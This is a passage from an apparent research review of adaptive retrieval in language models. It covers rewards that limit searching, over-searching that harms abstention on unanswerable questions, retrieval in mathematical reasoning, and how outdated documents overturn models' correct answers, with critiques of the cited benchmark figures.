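On ordinary test sets, IKEA's lead over Search-R1 is less secure. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained both from Qwen2.5 base models and tested them on seven datasets. IKEA led by 38.2 to 37.2 at 3 billion parameters but trailed by 40.2 to 41.5 at 7 billion. The larger IKEA model did better on all three sets of single-fact questions, but it did worse on three of the four sets that require combining facts and tied on the fourth. This is what one would expect from a reward that discourages a second or third search. SOAR is a competing method, but its developers had no obvious reason to favour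 either IKEA or Search-R1.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each system's reasoning depended on the retrieved text. It judged that the reasoning did not depend on the text in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1 and 13.4% for IKEA. Their own method has the model write down what it remembers separately from what it finds, then state which it used. This reduced the rate to about 4%. They call the problem evidence fabrication, but the judge was told to ignore whether the answer was correct. A model that searched, found nothing useful and correctly relied on memory could therefore count as fabricating evidence.

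### SAAS: labels that change during training

IKEA labelled questions easy or hard before training and never updated the labels. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions a model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some of the rise may come from better recall, which Self-Search Reinforcement Learning also produced without any real searches. Some may come from the model learning to phrase answers as the scoring expects. Either way, labels made at the start would be wrong for many questions by the end.

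They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty for search calls. The model searched much less, even when it needed to. Its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

Their system, SAAS, instead repeats the paired runs throughout training:

1. For each question, the current model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled.
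2. If enough of the attempts without search are right, the question needs no search. If none are right but at least one attempt with search is, the question needs search. Anything else is undetermined.
3. Each attempt earns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its answer matches the reference answer.
4. If the answer is completely right, SAAS subtracts a penalty α for every search on a question that needs none. On a question that needs search, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used. Undetermined questions have no penalty.

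Suppose α is 0.1 and a model gives the right answer after three searches. If the question needed no search, the reward is 0.7. If it needed search and another attempt succeeded with two searches, the reward is 0.9. Searching carries no penalty when the answer is wrong, so the model can't raise its reward by guessing instead of looking something up.

SAAS turns the penalties on only after accuracy stops improving, so the model first learns to search well and then learns when to hold back. These are the results averaged over seven datasets, including those of two other systems that regulate searching:

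| Method | 3B accuracy | Searches per question | 7B accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.1 | 0 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 38.7 | 1.69 | 47.6 | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

SAAS made the fewest searches at both model sizes. It was the most accurate method at 3 billion parameters and the second most accurate at 7 billion, 1.1 points behind HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps and made more than twice as many searches. SAAS's 7B model also searched less on TriviaQA, where its memory is relatively good, than on PopQA, where many subjects are obscure (an average of 0.56 searches compared with 1.01).

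Contrary to what Tang and colleagues say, SAAS doesn't maintain accuracy everywhere. On Natural Questions, it scored about eight points below HiPRAG with the 7B model and nine below with the 3B one. A company with a tight budget may accept that loss in exchange for fewer searches, but someone checking the dose of a medicine probably wouldn't.

Chen and colleagues use the same comparison of paired runs in a different way. Their system, AKBE, has no penalty. It picks a good run for each question and trains the model to imitate it, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. If the model can answer without search, the example to imitate is a correct run with no searches, even when the searching runs were correct too. If only the runs with search succeed, it is the one with the fewest searches. If both fail, there is no example. They tested this on Qwen3-4B:

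| Method | Questions combining facts, exact match | Searches per question | Single-fact questions, exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4 | 3.16 | 55.0 | 1.41 |
| OTC-PO | 41.3 | 2.06 | 54.9 | 1.02 |
| AKBE, labels from a fixed model | 45.8 | 2.45 | 55.1 | 1.22 |
| AKBE, labels from the current model | 46.8 | 2.60 | 55.9 | 1.16 |

OTC-PO, which rewards fewer calls on every question, made the fewest searches. It lost no points on single-fact questions but about four on questions that combine facts, which often need several searches. Updating AKBE's labels during training added about one point compared with using labels made from a single trained model. This supports the idea that labels should be updated as the model changes, but most of the reduction in searches occurred without these updates.

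### Training on the Wikipedia of 2018

Nearly all these systems learned from the same few datasets. Search-R1, IKEA and SOAR trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and AKBE also searched Wikipedia. SAAS used the same seven test sets as Search-R1. None of the main tests of Self-RAG, Adapt-LLM, Search-R1, IKEA, SAAS or AKBE isolates facts that changed after the model's cutoff. Kim mentions recently updated information as a reason to search, but the main scores do not show how the trained models handled it.

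The old data could also train a model to search when its memory is more up to date. Qwen2.5's training text runs several years past 2018, so for some questions its memory is newer than the documents. For the question about Atlantic City's casinos, IKEA gives a reward of 0 if a model answers from memory with the newer figure, nine, and 1.4 if it searches the old Wikipedia once and answers eleven. SAAS would label the question as needing search, because every current answer from memory counts as wrong. Questions whose answers change over time are common in Natural Questions.

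In deployment the danger is the reverse, because the documents are usually newer than the model and the learned choice stays fixed. Suppose IKEA's reward is applied at the cutoff to a question about the officeholder, which the model answers correctly from memory with probability 0.98. Answering from memory earns an average reward of 1.57 and searching once earns 1.27, so the model learns to answer from memory. By the earlier formula for turnover, p(memory) falls below the threshold of 0.79 after about ten months. From then on, searching would earn the higher average reward, but training is over, so the model keeps its habit of answering from memory.

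Updating the labels during training doesn't solve this. SAAS can detect that a model has become better at recalling a fact because the model's attempts start to match the reference answer, so it can't detect that the fact has changed unless somebody updates the reference answer too.

*Smart-Searcher* rewards a model for using what it already knows and also trains it to memorise what it retrieves. If the documents are current, this could keep the weights up to date, but only until training stops. If the collection is old, the training could replace newer facts with older ones.

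Some developers do train on fresh material. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Search, which builds its questions from recent news and scientific papers, and SearchExpert, which starts from new copies of web pages. Both systems are meant to teach a model to search well during long research tasks. Li and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that a model can answer from memory. This makes sense for teaching search, but it removes every example in which the right choice is not to search. IKEA's results with only hard questions suggest that a model trained this way would search too much.

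Paired runs could supply the missing examples without any new method. A developer would collect facts of the same kind, such as who heads various governments, including some that changed after the cutoff and some that didn't. The developer would then check the reference answers on the day of training. For a changed fact, memory fails and a good search succeeds, so the label is "search". An unchanged fact would get "no search" whenever the model remembers it, even if it is just as likely to change next month. A model trained on those labels could learn which facts happened to change during a short period rather than which facts tend to change. To avoid that, the developer would have to set one label for the whole kind of question and keep updating it, as with the popularity rule's thresholds.

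## OverSearchQA, 2026: searches that cannot help

The systems that learn when to search train almost entirely on questions that have an answer. People also ask questions that cannot be answered as asked, and a better search engine will not help with those. Kim's example, "What is the capital of Georgia?", is one of them, because a search cannot determine which Georgia the user means. The right response is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer.

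Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured what search does to abstention. The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, built a set of 1,188 questions called OverSearchQA. Half are unanswerable, for one of three reasons:

| Reason | Unanswerable questions | Example | Similar question with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 146 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
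| False premise | 192 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Underspecified | 256 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

The unanswerable questions came from existing datasets, and the researchers removed any that a search might now answer. One of the removed questions asked when JJ died in the television series *Outer Banks*, and it had been labelled unanswerable while the character was still alive. The researchers then matched the remaining questions with answerable ones of similar wording and length, so that a model couldn't tell the two halves apart by style.

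The three categories come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which also had a category for facts that changed after a model's training. Xie and colleagues left that one out because a search should find the newer answer. OverSearchQA therefore measures the harm searching can do, but not the harm of failing to look up a fact that has changed.

Nine models answered every question with and without search. The search tool covered a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, and models could use it up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the judge's instructions count asking which Georgia the user means as abstention. Giving both capitals should also count, but answering only "Tbilisi" does not. A human annotator agreed with 84 of 100 judgements. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge marked an abstention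 and the annotator did not, so the abstention scores are probably slightly too high.

### More right answers, fewer abstentions

Searching raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.3 points, or 24%. It lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%, a loss of 7.0 points, or 13%.

| Reason | Answerable, no search | Answerable, search | Abstention, no search | Abstention, search |
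|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Underspecified | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |

At these rates, searching for everything gives more correct responses than never searching unless about two thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable, which is unlikely in any real product. More than half of the average loss in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained half a point.

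Xie and colleagues conclude that searching does the most damage on underspecified questions. Scores on those questions had the largest relative drop, 21%, but scores on questions with a false premise fell by more points. The bigger problem with underspecified questions, like the one about Georgia, is that models handled only 28% of them properly even without search.

Search still made some individual answers worse. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search explained that nobody has ever verified a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search pointed out that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, that might eat the rat.

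Newer models have similar trouble. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2026 on 889 unanswerable questions that take several steps to work through. For nine of the ten, access to search lowered the share of questions that the model declined for the right reason. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 39.6% to 26.8%, and the best model with search, Qwen3.5-397B, reached only 42.9%. All ten did worst on underspecified questions, scoring between 1% and 12%.

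The fall came partly from runs that used up all eight permitted searches and ended without a reply, which happened to Claude Sonnet 5 on 23% of the questions. Such runs waste money and the user's time, but they don't mislead anyone. An increase in invented answers was not the main reason for the fall, since the share of invented answers went down in eight of the ten models when search was available.

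### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare costs, the Apple and Duke researchers introduced Tokens Per Correctness, or TPC, the average cost of a correct response:

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches it makes. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one.

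Suppose a model answers four questions. Without search, it reads 100 tokens and writes 100 per question, so the weighted total for each is 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125. With one search per question, it reads 1,200 tokens and writes 200, so the total for each is 200 + 0.25 × 1,200 + 500 = 1,000, including 500 for the search.

| Question | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | Right | Right |
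| What was Lothrop Stoddard's occupation? | Wrong | Right |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Asks which one (correct) | "Tbilisi" (incorrect) |
| Who will win the 2050 World Cup? | Declines (correct) | Declines (correct) |
| TPC | 500 / 3 ≈ 167 | 4,000 / 3 ≈ 1,333 |

Searching gained one correct response and lost another, so the model paid eight times as much for the same score.

The weight of 500 is meant to reflect real prices, but it was miscalculated. Xie and colleagues quote $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. With that weight, the TPC with search in the example would be about 11,800. A weight of 500 would be right for a model priced at $10 per million output tokens.

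TPC alone also can't show that a search was wasteful. Across the nine models, it doubled from 382 to 765 when search was available, but the models also gave more correct responses. Whether those additional correct responses were worth the extra cost depends on the value of a right answer, which TPC doesn't measure.

It is more useful for finding the point where further searching stops helping. In a separate test, o4-mini used its own search tool, with a limit on the number of search turns:

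| Turns allowed | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven turns. Abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to nineteen turns. Raising the limit from three turns to nineteen nearly doubled the cost and lowered the overall score by 0.8 points, or roughly ten questions.

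More reasoning did not help either. As o4-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, TPC rose from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 0.5 points, or about three questions, and abstention fell by 1.2 points, or about seven. That drop is too small to show that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues have stronger evidence for this. They found that two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training.

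Xie and colleagues also counted needless searches directly. They took questions that six models had handled correctly, cut off the later searches and checked whether the response was still correct. The models had made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than they needed, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

### Why a search rarely reveals that there is no answer

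People write down what they know much more often than what nobody knows. A page about Tbilisi says that it is the capital of Georgia but doesn't mention that a reader might have meant the American state. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model therefore treats the lack of an answer as a sign that it hasn't searched hard enough.

GPT-4o-mini checked whether each retrieved document gave a reason to abstain, for example by contradicting the question's premise. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions did, depending on the model. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every document retrieved for a question gave such a reason, and 16% to 20% of the time when none did.

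Differences between the types of question could explain much of this gap. Models were fairly good at spotting false premises without searching, and a search for tigers' eggs is likely to find pages about tiger cubs, which would reveal the mistake. Searches on underspecified questions rarely find a warning that details are missing, and models did badly on these questions even without searching.

To test the cause more directly, the researchers added ten synthetic documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. The average abstention rate across six models rose from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the search tool often ranked these documents too low, or that ordinary documents outnumbered them. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about what models do when they read such a document.

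Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, avoided this problem by changing the search tool. They removed the pages needed to answer 557 questions, so a normal search returned irrelevant passages. In some runs, the tool instead reported that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the answer. This raised abstention from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A warning above the irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

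The message hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, whose abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory, which is a reasonable fallback when the collection lacks a fact that exists. They were right 39% of the time and wrong about 43%. Another limit is that the tool had advance information about which questions it could not answer. A simple detector using only the search scores caught 16% to 37% of the failed searches in runs with the smaller Qwen3 model.

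Bad search results can also make a model too cautious. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when all the retrieved documents were irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

### Prompts, stopping rules and training

Xie and colleagues tried three changes to the prompts as well as the added documents. These are the averages for six models, all with search available:

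| Method | Answerable questions right | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Tell the model that some questions are unanswerable | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Also give examples of abstaining | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Add documents about missing information | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

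Giving the models examples worked best, but they still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. It also lowered scores on the answerable ones by 1.8 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, that trade is worthwhile when more than about 12% of users' questions are unanswerable. Xie and colleagues do not report scores for these prompts with search switched off, so the gains may come from greater caution in general and have little to do with searching.

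In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The models called the results useless at least 97% of the time, yet most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and then answered only one of those questions on its own. When the software forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right. Putting the same stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly.

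Training is another option, but a reward that penalises extra searches, like the one Tang and colleagues used, gives a model no credit for declining a question. Adding unanswerable questions to the training set can fix that, though the result is hard to control. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model trained with 10% unanswerable questions refused 6% of the test questions. Raising the share to 20% increased refusals to 29% and lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 42.5%.

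### Retrieval during mathematical reasoning

A mathematics problem usually includes all the facts needed to solve it, so retrieval can help only by supplying a method. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, which has harder competition problems. The model could search collections of mathematical text and worked problems.

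| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step without retrieval | 82.1 | 44.2 |
| Always retrieve first | 75.8 | 42.4 |
| Let the model decide while reasoning | 83.2 | 50.6 |
| Only the runs in which it chose not to retrieve | 84.2 | 63.7 |
| Only the runs in which it chose to retrieve | 70.7 | 29.4 |

Retrieval did sometimes supply a missing step. In one problem, the model had to factor an expression completely. It assumed that x⁴ + 4 could not be factored when it worked without retrieval, but got the right answer when it could look up the identity x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2).

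Shakya and colleagues emphasise that the model did best when it chose not to retrieve. On MATH-500, those runs scored 19.5 points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which they take as evidence that the model can assess its own knowledge. But that compares 306 problems the model selected with all 500. The paper's detailed counts allow a fairer comparison, on the same problems:

| Problems | Number | Right with ordinary reasoning | Right when the model could retrieve |
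|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, did not retrieve | 1,227 | 1,010 | 1,033 |
| GSM8K, retrieved | 92 | 73 | 65 |
| MATH-500, did not retrieve | 306 | 164 | 195 |
| MATH-500, retrieved | 194 | 57 | 57 |

Ordinary reasoning solved 53.6% of the 306 problems, so about half of the 19.5-point gap exists because these problems were easier. The model was good at recognising difficulty, retrieving for 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest, but it was not good at recognising when retrieval would help. Compared with ordinary reasoning, the runs with retrieval corrected 25 answers and spoiled 25 on MATH-500, and corrected 6 and spoiled 14 on GSM8K.

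The other half of the gap, about ten points, can't come from retrieved text, because these runs had none. Some of it may be a selection effect. The model decided partway through its reasoning whether to search, so runs that were going smoothly were more likely to end without a search. The prompt was also different, and its suggestion to look up formulas and definitions may have changed how the model approached the problems. Running the same prompt with a search tool that always returned nothing would help separate these explanations.

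Retrieval may also have helped little because the collections were unsuitable. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models retrieved reasoning that another model had written while solving different problems. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised GPT-5's score from 86.7% to 91.7%, or three more problems, while retrieving mathematical web pages lowered it to 85.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more, from 53.3% to 80.0%. In *ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), inserting a similar solved problem after each stage of a model's reasoning raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2025 AIME from about 22% to 35.6%. Both methods retrieve for every problem, so these gains did not depend on the model choosing when to search.

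## Outdated documents that overturn correct answers, 2026

A search can replace a correct answer from memory with an older one, because pages stay online after the facts in them have changed. Even when a publisher has updated a page, the model may receive an old version. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own web pages, changed them and asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about them. All three tools reused stored copies, including copies they had fetched for other users, so answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. The answers didn't indicate how old the copy was. Such delays matter mainly for breaking news, and pages that are years out of date are a bigger danger for most other questions.

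Earlier research on conflicts between memory and supplied text used false documents rather than outdated ones. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name. In one altered passage, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Models they had trained on the original questions often still gave the memorised answer, and larger models did so more often. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer, which were more convincing than passages with a name swapped. GPT-4 gave its memorised answer only 9% of the time when every passage contradicted it, but 65% when one passage supported it and one did not. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered figures, names and dates in real documents.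 GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for the false one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

In ClashEval, models were less likely to accept a retrieved value the further it was from the truth. This tendency offers little protection against outdated advice, which can still look plausible because it was sensible when it was written.

### Reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy

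Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which the accepted answer to a question had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a current answer, an outdated answer and a short text supporting each, based on official sources that carry dates.

One of their examples of a reversal is the end of Chevron deference. From 1984, American courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what such a law means. Suppose a user asks a model whether a court must defer to the agency, and the model correctly answers no. The researchers would then ask again with a text from, say, 2015 that recommends deferring. If the model no longer gives the current answer, the outdated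 text has "poisoned" it. The measure is

P = correct answers from memory that the outdated text overturned / all correct answers from memory

A model that answered yes without any document would not count towards P, because the document did not cause its mistake. This probably excludes Llama 3.1 from the example, since its training data ends in December 2023.

Two small models took the medical questions with four versions of the prompt. The figures are for the 53 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from memory and the 51 that Qwen2.5 7B did:

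| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| Heading "most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| Heading "most current", told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

The instruction told the models to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. With the neutral heading, it made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. The higher rates partly measure how readily the models follow a developer's instruction, so the 30% and 37% are better evidence of how they treat outdated text without one. In the other three subjects, the rates under neutral wording were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen.

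The higher rates still matter in practice because developers tell models to rely on the documents they supply. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents more when told not to use its own knowledge than when told to use reasonable judgement.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models on all four subjects with the instruction and the "most current" heading, and ran a smaller test of GPT-5.5:

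| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Larger models were not reliably better at keeping their correct answers when given outdated documents, and in medicine they did worse. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly from memory. The paper describes only one prompt wording for this kind of test and does not give GPT-5.5's prompt separately, so GPT-5.5 was almost certainly told to follow the document. Its results rest on only 18 questions for software and 15 for platform policy.

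With the same instruction, a current medical text corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers that six Llama and Qwen models gave from memory and overturned none of their correct ones. The models could use a document well, but they did not distinguish enough between good and bad ones. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 27 models on common-sense and arithmetic questions. On average, the models adopted a document's correct answer 90% of the time when their own was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31% of the time when the document was wrong.

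Live search is less dependable than the 97% to 100% suggests. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. They found that models sometimes gave the old answer even though the search had returned current evidence. Outdated answers were more common when a model relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages.

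### What the one-line documents leave out

Each text in the poisoning tests is a single line made from a template, with a heading, a year and a recommendation, rather than a real document. A real page about Chevron deference would include legal reasoning, which might make it more persuasive, or a notice that the Supreme Court had overruled the case, which might make the model less likely to follow it. The researchers saved official copies of the sources for the other three subjects, but could automatically archive only 39 of the 87 medical pages.

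The main tests also gave the model one outdated text and nothing else, whereas a search usually returns several pages. In ClashEval, GPT-4o adopted the false answer from a single document 58% of the time in one set of runs, but 38% of the time when the model also saw four related documents.

GPT-4o marked the answers. It agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200, though on only 84% of the sampled answers about platform policy. Unclear answers counted as poisoned, but the effect of the instruction was almost the same when the researchers left them out.

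*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had already tested real text, using sentences that Wikipedia's editors had changed between monthly copies. Given the current passage and six others on the same subject that did not contain the answer, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Replacing one of the six with the outdated version of the current passage lowered the correct answers to 79.8% and raised the wrong ones to 15.9%, even though the prompt included today's date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The harm was smaller than in the one-line tests, which is unsurprising when the right answer is also in the prompt, but the result shows that outdated text does harm under more realistic conditions.

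### The same document on two dates

An outdated text and a current one differ in what they recommend as well as in age. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a known date of change and showed each model the same old text twice. In one prompt, today's date fell while the recommendation was still valid. In the other, it fell after the recommendation had ended. The model chose between the old answer and the new one, and everything except the date was identical. The measure is

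G = share of old answers while the text is valid − share of old answers after it has been superseded

A perfect model would give the old answer every time on the earlier date and never on the later one, for a G of 1. A model that ignored the date would score 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
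|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. With a stated end date, Qwen2.5 72B switched in all 50, and Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

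The researchers conclude that large models can apply a rule about validity but do not reliably infer one from ordinary dates. The second conclusion is a little too harsh. A model cannot tell from a 2015 text and a 2025 question whether anything changed in between, so it can switch only if it already has the change in its memory. The 50 cases do not seem to have been limited to changes that the models knew about, so a low score with dates alone can reflect ignorance of the change as well as a failure to use what the model knows.

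The versions with an end date are much easier because the model only has to compare two dates. Experiments on the large models' internal activity support this explanation. Copying the activity at today's date from one prompt into the other carried over essentially all of the preference for the old or new answer, while copying the activity at the document's date had almost no effect. The parts of the network most involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

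The practical lesson for developers is to store the date a document stopped applying as well as the date it was written. Court databases and official guidelines often record that one ruling or edition replaces another. Most web pages have no such record, and nobody can add an end date until the change has happened.

The small models also followed documents that they had flagged as doubtful. Asked to label the medical texts, Qwen2.5 7B called 86 of the 87 current ones "current" and 76 of the 87 outdated ones "uncertain". When told to follow the texts it had marked uncertain, it gave wrong answers to 36 of 49 questions that it could answer from memory. A system could instead discard any text that the model does not label current. With Qwen, this would have removed 77 of the outdated texts and only one current text, although the labels may mostly reflect the year on each text. With Llama 3.1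 8B, it would have removed every outdated text but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

### Ranking by date

Another remedy is to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated texts for each question, and re-ranked the search results with the score

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the text matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and supersession is 1 if the text explicitly mentions one recommendation replacing another. These are the shares of answers that were wrong before and after re-ranking:

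| Subject and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

Re-ranking lowered the rate by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were correct. Without dates, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. When the dates were wrong, the system never selected the current text, which was worse than ignoring dates. The paper calls all these wrong answers poisoned, but the totals imply that the count covers every question, including those the models could not answer from memory.

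In the best case, more than half of the answers were still wrong, probably because the formula gives newer texts only a small advantage. If a collection covers 30 years, a text that is five years newer gains 0.5 × 5/30, or about 0.08. An outdated text still outranks the newer one if its similarity is 0.17 higher. In an idealised test with correct dates, a simpler recency rule cut the number of poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude.

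Giving more weight to recency can also remove useful results. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent pages, the share of searches with an outdated page among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87% to 70%. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting by date can make results less relevant. One system in that study sorted statements by when it had read them, so an old statement would look new if the system read it again.

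The order of the passages within the prompt matters too, but the best order depends on the model. With one current passage, one outdated one and five irrelevant ones, Ouyang and colleagues got these shares of correct answers:

| Model | Most relevant first | Newest first | Newest last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.8% | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 37.9% | 60.4% |

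FreshPrompt puts the newest passage last. That order would have helped Qwen and hurt both Llama models, so developers have to test the order on the model they will use.

The newest page is also not always correct. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* points out that in HoH and a similar test set, nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by picking the newest. The paper introduces a harder set. One question asks who has won the most Album of the Year awards, and its misleading pages include two from 2026. One is unreliable and repeats a record from before February 2024. The other correctly names Taylor Swift as the performer with the most wins, but the question was not limited to performers. Sorting by date would put both pages near the top.

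### Estimating how current the sources are

The rule for when to search compares p(memory) with p(search), and outdated documents can make p(search) much lower than a developer expects. Let f be the chance that the retrieved text is current, a the chance of a right answer after reading a current text, and b the chance after reading an outdated one. Then

p(search) = f × a + (1 − f) × b

The medical results allow a rough estimate of when searching helps if the prompt tells the model to follow the document. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the 87 questions correctly from memory and 99% with a current text. With an outdated text, it would answer about 22% correctly, assuming that outdated texts corrected none of its mistakes. At these rates, searching raises accuracy only if the text is current more than 55% of the time.

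For GPT-5.5, the threshold is much higher. Assuming it took all 87 questions, it answered 95% correctly from memory and about 10% correctly with an outdated text. If it also got 99% right with a current text, search results would have to be current 96% of the time before searching helped. These figures apply only to questions whose answers have changed, because an old page is usually good enough for a fact that hasn't. But they show that a model with a better memory needs better sources for searching to help, and that a router can make the wrong choice even with a perfect estimate of what the model knows.

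Whether a page improves on the model's memory depends on the page's age and the time since the model's cutoff. With the invented figures for the officeholder, the model's memory has a 0.67 probability of being right eighteen months after the cutoff. A page that was correct when written has the same probability of still being right when it is about 19 months old. If the model accepts what it reads, an older page is more likely to mislead it than to help it.

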